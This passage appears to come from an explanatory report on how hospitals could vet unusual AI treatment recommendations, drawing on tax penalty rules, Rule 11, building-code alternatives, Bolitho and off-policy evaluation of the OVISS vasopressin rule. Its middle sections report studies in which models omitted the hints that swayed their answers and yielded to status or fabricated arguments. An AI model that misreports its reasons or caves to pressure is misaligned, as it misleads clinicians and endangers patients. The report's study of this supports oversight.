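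The AI's recommendation is not an authority, so the preparer has to look up whatever it cites. Suppose it cites *Simon v. Commissioner*, a 1995 case in which the federal appeals court that covers New York let two New York Philharmonic violinists depreciate their antique bows. The court reasoned that playing wears a bow out even if its value to collectors rises. The IRS announced that it disagreed with the decision.

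Under the regulation, a controlling decision of the taxpayer's own federal appeals court is substantial authority, even if most advisers disagree. *Simon* concerned an earlier version of the depreciation rules, so the preparer must check that its reasoning still applies. If it does, the violinist can claim the deduction without a disclosure form.

A violinist in Chicago would have a harder case because *Simon* does not bind the appeals court there. The preparer would have to weigh *Simon* and a similar decision about an antique bass viol against contrary authority, including an older case that denied a violinist depreciation on antique instruments. The IRS's announcement would count for very little because it is about 30 years old. If the preparer finds a reasonable basis but not substantial authority, the return should include a Form 8275 explaining that the bow is an antique and may be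 gaining value.

If the IRS then wins, the Chicago violinist owes the $15,000 with interest but no penalty for a substantial understatement. Without the form, the violinist would probably also owe a $3,000 penalty. An individual's understatement is substantial if it exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax (here, 10% is $4,000).

A taxpayer can also avoid the penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith, but relying on an AI's advice without checking it is unlikely to qualify. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, an investor who claims tax benefits on another person's word, without further inquiry, does not have reasonable cause.

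### Arguments for changing the law

Litigation has a lower minimum. A lawyer who files a document in an American federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its legal claims have support. *Rule 11 Sanctions* sets out that this support can come from existing law or from a nonfrivolous argument for changing it or creating new law. The lawyer must first make an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances.

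Tax rules set the "reasonable basis" standard well above "not frivolous", so a lawyer can make arguments in court that would be too weak for a tax return, even one that disclosed them. The difference makes sense because a judge hears the other side before accepting a legal argument, whereas the IRS never examines most returns. Lawyers also need room to argue for changes in the law, since courts rarely make them unless somebody asks.

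An argument can be frivolous even if the lawyer sincerely believes it. But the committee that revised the rule in 1993 wrote that judges should consider whether the lawyer found some support for it, including in minority opinions, law review articles or consultation with other lawyers. Professional opinion is therefore relevant under this rule, unlike in tax. Lawyers do not have to say that an argument would change the law, but the committee thought judges should be more tolerant of those who do.

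Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers must tell the court about controlling authority that directly contradicts their position if the other side has not. So a lawyer can follow an AI system's suggestion to ask a court to overrule a precedent, but has to cite the precedent and explain why it is wrong.

An invented citation is a different problem, because it misstates existing law. In the English case *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a barrister seeking housing for a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. The judge who first dealt with the citations thought a legal point that one of them supposedly supported was reasonable, but he still ordered the barrister and the law center that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI, but in June 2025 a more senior panel of the High Court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately cited fake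 cases. The panel referred her and the law center's solicitor to their regulators.

Checking an AI's citations and judging its argument take different skills. Anyone with a legal database can find out whether a case exists, and a competent lawyer can read it to see whether it supports the point. A lawyer who has confirmed both still has to decide whether the argument should succeed.

### What lawyers must say about using AI

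The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies existing professional duties to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do. How much they must verify its output depends on the tool and the task, but they remain responsible for the work and must check citations before submitting them to a court. They may also have to tell a client about the AI, for example when its output will influence a significant decision in the case. Following an AI's recommendation to build a lawsuit around an unusual legal theory would plausibly be such a decision.

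Courts disagree about whether they too should be told when AI was used. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) reports that the federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a notice on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI. New South Wales instead requires the author of AI-assisted written submissions to verify that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant.

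By contrast, the October 2026 final report of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, recommends no general duty for lawyers to declare AI use in pleadings or written arguments. Lawyers would remain responsible for accuracy under their existing duties, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

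The proposed rules for evidence are stricter. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, so that the evidence stays in their own words. Experts who used AI for the substance of a report would have to give enough detail for the other side to test it. The committee that writes the court rules would still have to put these recommendations into effect.

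The Council's distinction makes sense for unusual advice. A notice that a lawyer used AI does not help a judge spot a weak argument, since most AI-assisted briefs probably make ordinary arguments. To do that, the judge needs to see the authorities. With an expert's opinion, a judge often can't check the conclusion directly, so how the expert reached it matters more.

### Alternative designs in engineering

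Most buildings follow a code's detailed instructions on matters such as fire resistance and structural strength. The International Building Code, a model code that most American states and cities adopt in some form, also allows designs that it does not prescribe. The local building official must approve an alternative that meets the code's intent and at least equals the prescribed design in quality, strength, effectiveness, fire resistance, durability and safety. The applicant must supply the proof, usually calculations or test results, and an official who rejects the design must explain why in writing.

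This is a test of performance. If an AI system proposed a floor beam with a third less steel, the applicant would have to show that the beam could carry the required loads and survive a fire for long enough, and that it would last. The official would not need to ask how many engineers would use it. A beam that was as strong as the standard one but failed sooner in a fire would not pass.

Tall buildings in earthquake zones illustrate the process. Where the danger is high, American standards generally limit buildings that resist earthquakes with concrete walls alone to 240 feet. Engineers have designed much taller towers of this kind on the West Coast by the alternative route. They simulate how the building would respond to strong earthquakes, at least 11 under the current national standard, and compare its movement and damage with limits agreed in advance.

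Independent engineers then review the assumptions, the computer model and the results. The 2024 edition of the code lets an official require a report from a peer reviewer the official has approved, so applicants can't just pick a sympathetic colleague. The design engineer is still responsible for the building.

Peer review can miss problems outside the reviewers' brief. San Francisco's Millennium Tower, a 58-story building that opened in 2009, had sunk about 16 inches by 2016. Structural engineers had reviewed the design, but no independent soils specialist had. A hospital could make the same mistake by having only a cancer specialist review an AI's proposed drug combination when the main danger is to the patient's kidneys.

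### What medicine could borrow

| | Tax position | Court argument | Alternative building design |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is graded** | The weight of legal authority for and against | Whether existing law or a nonfrivolous argument for changing it supports the claim | Whether it performs at least as well as the prescribed design |
| **Who checks** | The preparer before filing, then perhaps the IRS and a court | The lawyer who signs, then the opponent and the judge | The building official, often with independent reviewers, before construction |
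| **What must be disclosed** | The position and its facts, if it has only a reasonable basis | Controlling authority against it, and AI use in some courts | The departure from the code and the evidence of equivalence |
| **How to fix a mistake** | Pay the tax and interest | Withdraw the argument, or appeal a ruling based on it | Strengthen or rebuild, if the building has not already failed |

Medicine could most easily borrow the tax rule that an adviser's opinion is not an authority. A reviewer would give no credit to an AI's confidence or another doctor's bare endorsement, and would look for the studies and patient data behind them. The reviewer would also have to find the strongest contrary evidence, as in the violinist's case.

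Hospitals could also require more disclosure for recommendations with weaker support. A doctor might need only an ordinary note in the patient's record to act on a well-supported minority recommendation, but have to send a weaker one to a review committee with an explanation of what is unusual about it. The disclosure will accomplish little unless someone reads these reports. As with tax shelters, hospitals could ask for stronger support when there is reason for suspicion, such as when the company that sells the AI also sells the drug it recommends.

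The tax percentages would not transfer to medicine, because they measure the chance of being right and don't account for what happens if the position is wrong. That is tolerable in tax, where a wrong position usually costs money that the taxpayer can repay. But a drug with a 40% chance of working and a 5% risk of death could be an excellent choice for a dying patient like Joseph Coates and a terrible one for a patient with a mild rash.

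Tax and litigation rules also let people withdraw a position before they are penalized. A taxpayer can often avoid the penalty by correcting a return before the IRS contacts them, and Rule 11 generally gives a lawyer 21 days to withdraw a challenged argument before the opponent can ask for sanctions. Some medical decisions can also be reversed, though removing a healthy organ cannot. A doctor who withholds anticoagulants from a patient with a small clot can start them if an ultrasound finds another, although a dangerous clot could reach the lungs first.

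For treatments that can't be reversed, engineering is a better model than tax, because it requires proof and independent review before anyone acts. But proof is harder to get in medicine. Engineers can load a sample beam until it breaks, and they understand steel far better than doctors understand most diseases. Doctors usually can't show that a new treatment is equivalent to the standard one without data from patients who have had it. Waiting for review is also more dangerous in medicine than in construction, because a patient as sick as Coates may die in the meantime.

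## Checking the facts and reasoning behind the recommendation

Doctors can check the argument for an unusual treatment before anyone acts on it, even without proof that the treatment will work. English courts do something similar with expert witnesses. Since the House of Lords decided *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* in 1997, a professional opinion has had to make sense as well as have respectable supporters.

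### The logical test

Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in a London hospital with breathing difficulties. Twice in one afternoon he struggled badly for breath, and each time a nurse called the senior doctor, who did not come. His heart then stopped, and he suffered severe brain damage. A tube in his windpipe after the second episode would have prevented this. The doctor should have come, but she said she would not have inserted a tube even if she had been there. The family therefore had to show that not inserting one would itself have been negligent.

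Five expert witnesses thought any competent doctor would have inserted a tube, at least after the second episode. Three others thought Patrick's symptoms did not call for one. The trial judge regarded both views as responsible, so under *Bolam* the family lost.

Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the Lords' judgment, agreed with the result but said that support from respectable experts is not always enough. When an opinion involves weighing risks against benefits, the judge must be satisfied that the experts "directed their minds to the question of comparative risks and benefits" and reached a defensible conclusion. The hospital's three experts passed this *logical test* because inserting a tube is dangerous for a small child and they thought a total collapse had been unlikely.

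Experts seldom fail the test, as Browne-Wilkinson expected, since he thought distinguished experts' views would nearly always be reasonable. Mulheron (2010), in *Trumping Bolam*, cites more than a dozen cases in which a court compared the risks and benefits and found no negligence, and far fewer in which the expert's reasoning failed. These cases are only examples, so they don't give a failure rate. Heywood, in *Litigating Labour*, argues that judges have applied the test unevenly in childbirth cases and have been too quick to accept unreasonable risks to mothers and babies.

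An AI recommendation should not get the benefit of the doubt that judges give to experts, who have trained and practiced in the field and have to answer questions in court. Judges also have good reason to be cautious because they are deciding whether to condemn someone for a past decision. A hospital reviewer is deciding whether to treat a patient in an unusual way and can ask for a better argument first.

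### What made expert opinions indefensible

Courts have rejected some experts' opinions because the experts weighed the risks badly. In *Marriott*, one of the cases Mulheron summarizes, a man still had headaches and no appetite eight days after a head injury. His family doctor left him at home and told his wife to call if he got worse. He had a lesion inside his skull, which left him paralyzed. The doctor's expert defended the decision because the chance of such a lesion was very small. The court rejected this defense because the consequences of a lesion would be disastrous and a hospital could easily have scanned him.

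The experts in *Reynolds* made the opposite mistake. A pregnant woman arrived at a hospital with complications, and the staff did not examine her internally because of the risk of infection. Her baby was starved of oxygen during birth. The risk of infection was real but minimal, so it could not justify skipping an examination that might have revealed a much greater danger.

Other opinions conflicted with the facts. In *Penney*, screeners classified cervical smears as negative although the slides showed abnormalities, and three women developed cancer. The hospital's experts could not reconcile the classification with what was on the slides. In *Purver*, a baby's heart rate fell so far during labor that doctors had about ten minutes to deliver the baby before it risked brain damage. An expert defended a decision to keep trying to pull the baby out instead of performing a caesarean section.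 The judge held that no logical argument could support aiming for a delivery that took longer than ten minutes.

An expert can also answer the wrong question. Exchange Chambers' *Marking the boundaries of Bolam* describes a 2017 case, *Muller*, in which a pathologist missed a melanoma. The hospital's expert testified that a generally competent pathologist might have missed it too. That was a reason to forgive the error, but the legal test is whether the work met the required standard, and the judge found the expert's reasoning indefensible.

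Some experts give hardly any reasons for their opinions. In *Bradfield-Kay v Cope* (2020), the patient's expert said that the surgeon had no reason to leave part of an artificial hip protruding where a tendon could catch on it. The surgeon's expert disagreed, but according to clinicalnegligence.blog's *Breach of duty* (2020), the judge criticized him for not clearly explaining why.

Judges must follow a similar rule when they reject an expert's opinion. In *Glicksman*, an appeal court set aside a finding of negligence because the trial judge had not given a reasoned rebuttal of the experts. In *Burne v A*, the appeal court ordered a retrial because nobody had asked the experts about the supposed flaw in their logic. Hospital reviewers should likewise name the flaw they have found, not just say that the recommendation seems wrong, and let a supporter of the recommendation respond. The supporter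 should also give reasons beyond the fact that the AI recommended it.

Heywood adds that logic and reasonableness are different, although the judge in one childbirth case, *C v North Cumbria*, appeared to treat them as the same. An opinion can follow logically from its premises and still give too little weight to a serious danger, so a reviewer has to check both its logic and its reasonableness.

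### Six steps for an AI recommendation

The court cases suggest a procedure for checking an AI recommendation:

1. Confirm the case facts. Compare what the system used with the patient's record and, where possible, with the patient. Note anything important that it did not receive.
2. List the premises, including unstated ones. An argument that relies on a study usually assumes that this patient resembles the people in the study.
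3. Open each cited source. Check that it exists, that it supports the claim, and that it measured an outcome the patient cares about.
4. Test whether the conclusion follows. Accept every premise for the moment, then ask whether a sensible doctor could still choose differently.
5. Look for an omitted risk or alternative. The comparison should include every realistic option, not just the two that the argument mentions.
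6. Ask what finding would change the advice. If no fact about the patient would change it, the argument is not really about this patient.

A classifier or a treatment policy does not produce an argument for its recommendation, so a specialist would have to construct one and check it using the same steps. Many of the premises behind a novel recommendation will concern how the disease and the drugs work, and the specialist may have to check those against laboratory studies.

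### A worked example

Take again the 75-year-old with the small lung clot whom Pozzi and colleagues describe. Suppose that a language model recommends monitoring without anticoagulants, which few of the California doctors chose for their patients. It argues that:

- the patient has a single small clot and clear leg veins
- only 3.1% of such patients have another clot within 90 days
- the bleeding history and kidney disease make anticoagulants risky
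- monitoring is therefore safer.

**The facts.** A second radiologist confirms that there is one small clot. The record confirms the kidney disease and dates the bleeding to last year. But it contains an ultrasound of the right leg only, and the model applied "no clot seen" to both legs. The left leg therefore hasn't been shown to be clear, and a clot there could break off and travel to the lungs. The recommendation may still be right, but nobody should act on it until someone has scanned the left leg. Suppose that scan is clear.

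The argument also has three unstated premises: that the patient resembles the people the 3.1% figure is based on, that someone will carry out the monitoring, and that a serious bleed is at least roughly as bad as another clot.

The 3.1% recurrence rate comes from Le Gal, Kovacs and colleagues' 2022 study of 266 untreated patients. The figure is correct, and the rate was lower (2.1%) for patients with a single clot. But only eight of the 266 had another clot, so the estimate is imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The rate was also higher than the researchers had expected, even though they enrolled only low-risk patients. A reviewer should therefore check how many participants were as old as this patient or had kidney disease.

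The argument includes a figure for clots but none for bleeding, so its conclusion does not yet follow. If anticoagulants would prevent two clots and cause four serious bleeds in every 100 patients like this one, monitoring is better unless a clot is more than twice as bad as a bleed. If they would still prevent two clots but cause only one serious bleed, anticoagulation is better unless a bleed is more than twice as bad as a clot. The doctor needs an estimate of this patient's bleeding risk and the patient's own view of which outcome is worse.

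The model compared only monitoring and full treatment. It omitted a short course of anticoagulants, which has a lower risk of bleeding than full treatment. It also omitted the cause of the clot, which the doctor should find out because an undiagnosed cancer would make another clot more likely.

**What would change the advice.** The advice would have changed if the patient had a clot in the left leg, if the bleeding had come from an ulcer that doctors have since cured, or if the patient lived alone and far from a hospital. The reviewer should list such findings before checking for them, because people can easily explain away an awkward result afterwards.

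The conventional recommendation needs the same scrutiny. PE-TER, the imaginary system in Pozzi and colleagues' example, recommends full-dose anticoagulation because that treatment worked best in patients who were stable and otherwise healthy. A patient with chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding is not otherwise healthy, so PE-TER's argument also has a false premise. A scan was enough to fix the argument for monitoring, but fixing PE-TER's would take data on patients who bleed easily.

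### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A *faithful explanation* reports what produced the AI's output. The argument for monitoring could be unfaithful even if every premise were true. For example, the model might have recommended monitoring because the doctor's notes hinted at a preference for it, then produced a medical argument that left out the hint.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons reflect what produced its output by changing an input and checking whether the output and the reasons change together. Suppose the stated reason for recommending monitoring instead of anticoagulants is the patient's bleeding history. A reviewer could delete that history and run the model again. If the output changes to anticoagulants, the bleeding history mattered. If the output is still monitoring, but with another reason, the recommendation did not depend on the bleeding history.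 That is a warning sign but not proof that the original explanation was unfaithful, because both reasons may have been good and either may have been enough to support the recommendation.

The reviewer could also add something that should not matter, such as a note that a senior colleague favors anticoagulants. If the recommendation changes and the new argument does not mention the colleague, the explanation is unfaithful. Language models can give different answers to identical prompts, so the reviewer should run each version several times.

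In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on two models that write out their reasoning before answering, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and R1's 39%. Claude's reasoning was also longer on average when it left out the hint, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily a more honest one.

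*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasons models gave for their answers, including answers to medical questions, with the information that influenced those answers. The researchers used a language model to change one piece of information in a question at a time, such as a symptom, and measured how much each change affected the answers. In some cases, the models' explanations were misleading about which clinical evidence had influenced the answer.

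Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the same percentages may not apply to a hospital's own system. The hospital can run the test on its system using a sample of past cases.

### How a doctor's opinion changes the advice

Doctors often tell a model what they think before asking for its view. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. The researchers tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, running each case 20 times. The models received each case first alone, then with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, plus an instruction to do their own analysis anyway. In another version, the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with mistakes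 an inexperienced doctor might make.

Seeing the expert's list raised the share of runs in which a model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's from 65.8% to 93.5%. The models also included the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain was probably copying, since the expert's list contained the answer.

The misleading list reduced the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points, but the effect varied greatly between models. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and did not fall for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting.

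The clinicians who graded the doctor's bad suggestions judged that some could have killed the patient. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of these potentially fatal suggestions at least once. When the researchers kept only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of a model's runs, the figure fell to 5.3%, but this filter also discarded about a fifth of the expert's helpful suggestions.

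Lopez and colleagues did not test whether the models' stated reasons were faithful, but their results show why faithfulness matters to a reviewer. A doctor with an unusual theory could mention it to a model, get it back as the model's own analysis, and mistake it for independent support. To avoid this, the doctor should get the model's recommendation before entering an opinion, and should save the exact prompt so that a reviewer can see what the model received. If the opinion has to go in first, it helps to add that the doctor is not confident in it. In tests on three models, such a statement restored the accuracy lost to the misleading list and kept the benefit of the expert's list.

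The researchers also argued with the models about their diagnoses. GPT-4o always changed a wrong diagnosis when given an argument for the correct one, but it also changed a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when given an argument for a plausible wrong one. OpenAI's GPT-5, with its reasoning turned on, gave up a correct diagnosis only about 6% to 7% of the time, but it accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time. So GPT-4o's agreement with an argument was almost worthless as evidence that the argument was right, and GPT-5's refusal to change its diagnosis was not much better as evidence that the diagnosis was right.

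In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of pressure change a model's answers. They gave three models 308 multiple-choice medical questions and kept each case the same while varying who disagreed and how. In one experiment, a clinician told GPT-4o that its answer was wrong and proposed another. Some versions of the message added the clinician's professional status, a supporting argument or both. The arguments for correct answers were valid, and those for wrong answers were fabricated.

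| What the clinician's message included | Correct answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the proposed answer | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Professional status | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| A supporting argument | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Both | 38.7% | 97.8% |

Arguments had far more effect than status, but GPT-4o was not good at rejecting false ones. It had written the fabricated arguments itself, after the researchers told it that the wrong answer was correct, and they still overturned its own correct answer in nearly a third of trials. A persuasive argument from a language model is therefore weak evidence that its conclusion is true.

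GPT-4o changed 1.4% of its correct answers when one physician named a wrong answer, 22.0% when three physicians agreed on a wrong answer, and 24.1% when a hospital review committee named one. When the message added that a clinical guideline supported the model's original answer, these figures fell to between 0% and 1.3%, even though the model could not check that the guideline existed.

The model's stated confidence was little help in identifying its wrong answers. In one set of high-risk cases, the researchers told GPT-4o that the physician had been right in all nine previous cases. Its stated confidence then averaged 91.5 out of 100 when its answer was wrong and 92.0 when it was right.

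These were exam-style questions with one correct answer, and GPT-4o is an old model, but the newer Claude Sonnet 5 also responded to status. It adopted a specialist's differing answer 14.4% of the time and a medical student's 3.5% of the time. A doctor who dislikes a recommendation that departs from usual practice may therefore be able to talk a model out of it without learning much about whether it was right. The doctor would learn more by correcting a specific fact, running the case again in a new conversation, and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

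### Whether a doctor needs reasons at all

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, concludes that careful testing of a system's accuracy matters more than an account of how it reaches its answers. London points out that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Theories about how a treatment works are also often wrong. Surgeons who performed radical mastectomies, for example, had a persuasive but mistaken theory of how breast cancer spread.

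Durán and Jongsma (2021) similarly argue in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* that a doctor can be justified in believing an AI's output if the process that produced it is reliable, even if nobody can follow the process. Evidence of reliability includes tests of the software and its record of success and failure. But they do not think a reliable output is enough to justify treatment, since the doctor still has to consider whether the recommended action is desirable for the patient.

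Critics reply that doctors owe their patients reasons. According to Pozzi and colleagues, Bjerring and Busch (2021) accept that a doctor should believe a system with superior knowledge, but think that following it would violate central principles of patient-centered medicine. Pozzi and colleagues add that doctors must be able to reconstruct the reasons for a treatment when a patient asks, in order to be accountable.

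*The Consequences of the AI Act and Proposed AI Liability Directive* raises the possibility that a doctor whose patient was injured might legally have to show that the AI's output fitted the doctor's own medical understanding, or even explain how the AI reached it. Haden thinks it would be unfair to expect doctors to acquire that technical knowledge on top of their medical training. Regulators also sometimes want reasons that a professional can review.

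Much of this dispute arises because "reasons" can mean either the medical case for a recommendation or an account of how the model produced it. A patient who asks "Why aren't you giving me blood thinners?" wants to hear about clots and bleeding. A doctor who has worked through the six steps can answer honestly without knowing how the model works. London is right that an account of the model's inner workings isn't essential, but the doctor still needs medical reasons.

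Reliability is also a weaker defense for recommendations that depart from majority practice than for ordinary ones. A system that is 95% accurate over 1,000 cases and departs from majority practice in 50 of them could be wrong in all 50. London's argument works best when a system has made the same kind of departure often enough for someone to check the results. People could tell that aspirin relieved pain because so many took it. A novel recommendation has no such record, so the decision to act on it has to depend more on the medical reasons.

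### What a sound argument from an unfaithful system is worth

Suppose the argument for monitoring the 75-year-old passes all six steps, but the reviewer finds that the model recommends monitoring even for patients with no history of bleeding. The model's explanation was probably unfaithful, but this doesn't weaken the argument, because its premises are about the patient, clots and drugs, and the reviewer has checked them. A doctor would have just as much reason to accept the same argument if they found it on an unsigned note, and can defend it as their own.

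However, the doctor should stop counting the AI's recommendation as additional support. When a system has a good record and its explanation is faithful, its agreement is some evidence that the argument leaves out nothing important. But a system whose explanation is unfaithful may have reached its recommendation for a bad reason that happened to lead to the same conclusion. One sound argument also doesn't make the next one trustworthy, so the reviewer has to check each from the beginning.

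Unlike a valid mathematical proof, an argument for a treatment can also mislead by leaving out a serious risk, even if every statement in it is true. This is a particular danger with language models, which can write a fluent case for almost any option. A reviewer can reduce this danger by asking a specialist to write the best case for the conventional treatment, checking it as carefully as the AI's case, and comparing the two.

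A recommendation can be right even when the argument for it is bad, because the system may have detected a real pattern that is missing from its written reasons. But a doctor who cannot find a sound argument for the recommended treatment should not follow the recommendation without good evidence of what happens to patients who receive that treatment.

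## Checking the outcome evidence for the recommended action

The case for radical mastectomy was persuasive but wrong. So a doctor who has checked the reasoning behind an unusual recommendation still needs *outcome evidence*, which is data comparing what happens to people with and without the recommended action.

Developers often supply evidence that their system is accurate in general, rather than evidence that the recommended action improves outcomes. Suppose a system correctly puts one septic patient's risk of dying at 60% and another's at 20%. Those predictions would be equally accurate whether vasopressin helped both patients, neither, or only the second.

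In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained models on intensive care records to predict how sick patients with sepsis would be 6, 12 and 18 hours later. The models did almost as well without data on the fluids and blood pressure drugs that doctors gave, or with the doses shuffled between patients. A model can therefore predict the course of sepsis having learned almost nothing about how treatment affects it. Park and colleagues suspect that doctors' choices varied too little to produce measurable differences in outcome, which would be a problem for any system that learns treatment from such records.

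Evidence about a treatment rule's average results is closer to what the doctor needs, though a good average can still hide bad departures.

### What OVISS found

In their vasopressin study, OVISS, Kalimouttou and colleagues trained their rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, then tested it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on the 10,217 patients in three outside datasets.

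The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of the outside patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%. It would also have started the drug when patients were on a lower median dose of norepinephrine, 0.20 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min) against 0.37, and had less organ damage. It did not always start the drug sooner, since its median start was an hour later than the clinicians' in the data from one Boston hospital.

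In the study, the rule's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). When care matched the rule, the adjusted odds of dying in the hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If following the rule caused that whole difference, and 40% of patients would otherwise have died, it would cut the death rate to about 35%.

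That would be a large benefit. But both results are estimates from the records of patients whose doctors never saw the rule's advice.

### Estimating a rule's results from other people's decisions

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how well a different policy would do. The usual approach is to find patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy being evaluated recommends, and to count them more heavily so that they represent the rest.

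The version in OVISS, weighted importance sampling, starts with a ratio for each decision:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the patient's state at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what the doctor did. The top of the fraction is the probability that the rule would do the same, and the bottom is the probability that doctors do it for patients in that state. Suppose the rule always starts vasopressin in a certain state and doctors start it 30% of the time. A patient in that state who got the drug has a ratio of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and one who did not has a ratio of 0.

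Multiplying a patient's ratios gives that patient's weight:

$$w_i = \rho_1 \times \rho_2 \times \cdots \times \rho_T$$

A single zero makes the whole weight zero, so under a fixed rule a record counts only if the doctors followed the rule at every step. Researchers sometimes soften the rule so that a mismatch lowers the weight without making it zero.

The estimated value of the rule is then a weighted average of the patients' total rewards, $G_i$:

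$$\hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Researchers don't know the true probabilities in the first fraction's denominator, so they have to estimate them with a model of how clinicians behave, and any errors multiply from step to step. *OVISS*, a review on the critical care website The Bottom Line, points out that the study gives no data on how accurate its model of the clinicians was.

Even with the right probabilities, a few patients can dominate the average. Suppose three patients have weights of 10, 1 and 1. If the first survived and the others died, the estimated survival rate is 10/12, or 83%. If the first died and the others survived, it is 17%. The *effective sample size* measures this problem:

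$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For these three patients it is 144/102, or 1.4. The estimate is about as reliable as one from 1.4 equally weighted patients.

### Why departures leave so few records

If a fixed rule covers five decisions per patient and doctors match it with probability 0.3 at each one, the share of records that match throughout is 0.3⁵, or 0.243%. That is about 24 of every 10,000 patients, each representing more than 400 others. If 10 of the 24 died, the true death rate under the rule could plausibly be from 25% to 60%. If doctors already followed the rule 90% of the time at each step, about 5,900 of the 10,000 records would match.

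So the more a rule departs from practice, the less evidence the records contain about it. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, and expected the method to be most reliable for refining existing practice rather than discovering new treatments. When they evaluated one sepsis policy on 3,855 patients, the effective sample size was only a few dozen.

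OVISS divided each patient's stay into as many as 120 hourly decisions. The rule recommended vasopressin for 2,362 of the patients who received it, but only 338 of them (14%) got it in the hour the rule recommended. Roughly 6,500 other patients never received vasopressin, although the rule recommended it. The main article does not report an effective sample size, which is the first number a hospital should ask for.

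The patients who do match are also unlikely to be typical. The Bottom Line argues that clinicians' decisions probably vary most in difficult cases, so an evaluation that relies on matching will over-represent clear-cut cases. Doctors are more likely to want help with the difficult ones.

The analysis that produced the odds ratio of 0.81 avoids part of this problem by comparing care hour by hour, so a patient's record can contribute even if it doesn't match throughout. It gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual. If only 20% of similar patients received vasopressin, each one who did counts five times. The researchers capped the largest weights to keep the result stable, and reviewers at The Bottom Line would like to know how many they capped.

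In this analysis, an hour counts as matching if the doctor did what the rule recommended, whether that was starting vasopressin or holding off. The 0.81 therefore measures agreement with the rule, not the effect of giving vasopressin.

### Confounding

*Confounding* is distortion caused by an unrecorded factor that affects both the treatment given and the outcome. Recorded factors can distort a comparison in the same way until researchers adjust for them. This distortion can be large, as it was with vasopressin.

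*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used two of the databases from OVISS. In the larger one, 53.8% of patients whose doctors added vasopressin early died in the hospital, compared with 38.1% of those who had norepinephrine alone. However, the patients given vasopressin were sicker and were already on more than twice the median dose of norepinephrine. After the researchers adjusted for 24 characteristics, the difference shrank to 1.6 percentage points, with an interval from 7.8 points in favor of vasopressin to 5.5 points against.

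Researchers can't adjust for what the records leave out, such as a move to *comfort care*, which aims to relieve suffering instead of prolonging life. According to *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), doctors frequently withdraw blood pressure drugs because a patient is moving to comfort care, and the records have no label for this. The measurements used by the OVISS rule don't include the goals of care either. Suppose a family asks the doctors to stop aggressive treatment, so they don't add vasopressin even though the rule recommends it, and the patient dies. The analysis counts this as a death after care that departed from the rule, which makes the rule look better than it is.

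Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest another possibility, that early vasopressin is a sign of a vigilant team. Such a team would probably do many other things well. Confounding can also make a rule look worse. If doctors give vasopressin to patients who look sicker than their test results suggest, the patients whose care matches the rule will include more who were already likely to die.

### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

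An *E-value* is the minimum strength that an unrecorded factor would need in order to explain a result away completely. For a relative risk (RR) above 1, the formula is:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR \times (RR - 1)}$$

OVISS reported an odds ratio below 1, so the calculation takes two steps of preparation. When an outcome is as common as death was in these patients, the square root of the odds ratio is a reasonable approximation to the relative risk. The square root of 0.81 is 0.90. Inverting that to get a number above 1 gives 1/0.90, or 1.11. Then:

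$$E = 1.11 + \sqrt{1.11 \times 0.11} \approx 1.46$$

A hidden factor could therefore account for the entire result if it raised the risk of death by 46% and was 46% more common among patients whose care did not match the rule. The same calculation for the weaker end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives about 27% for both figures. A factor of that strength would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

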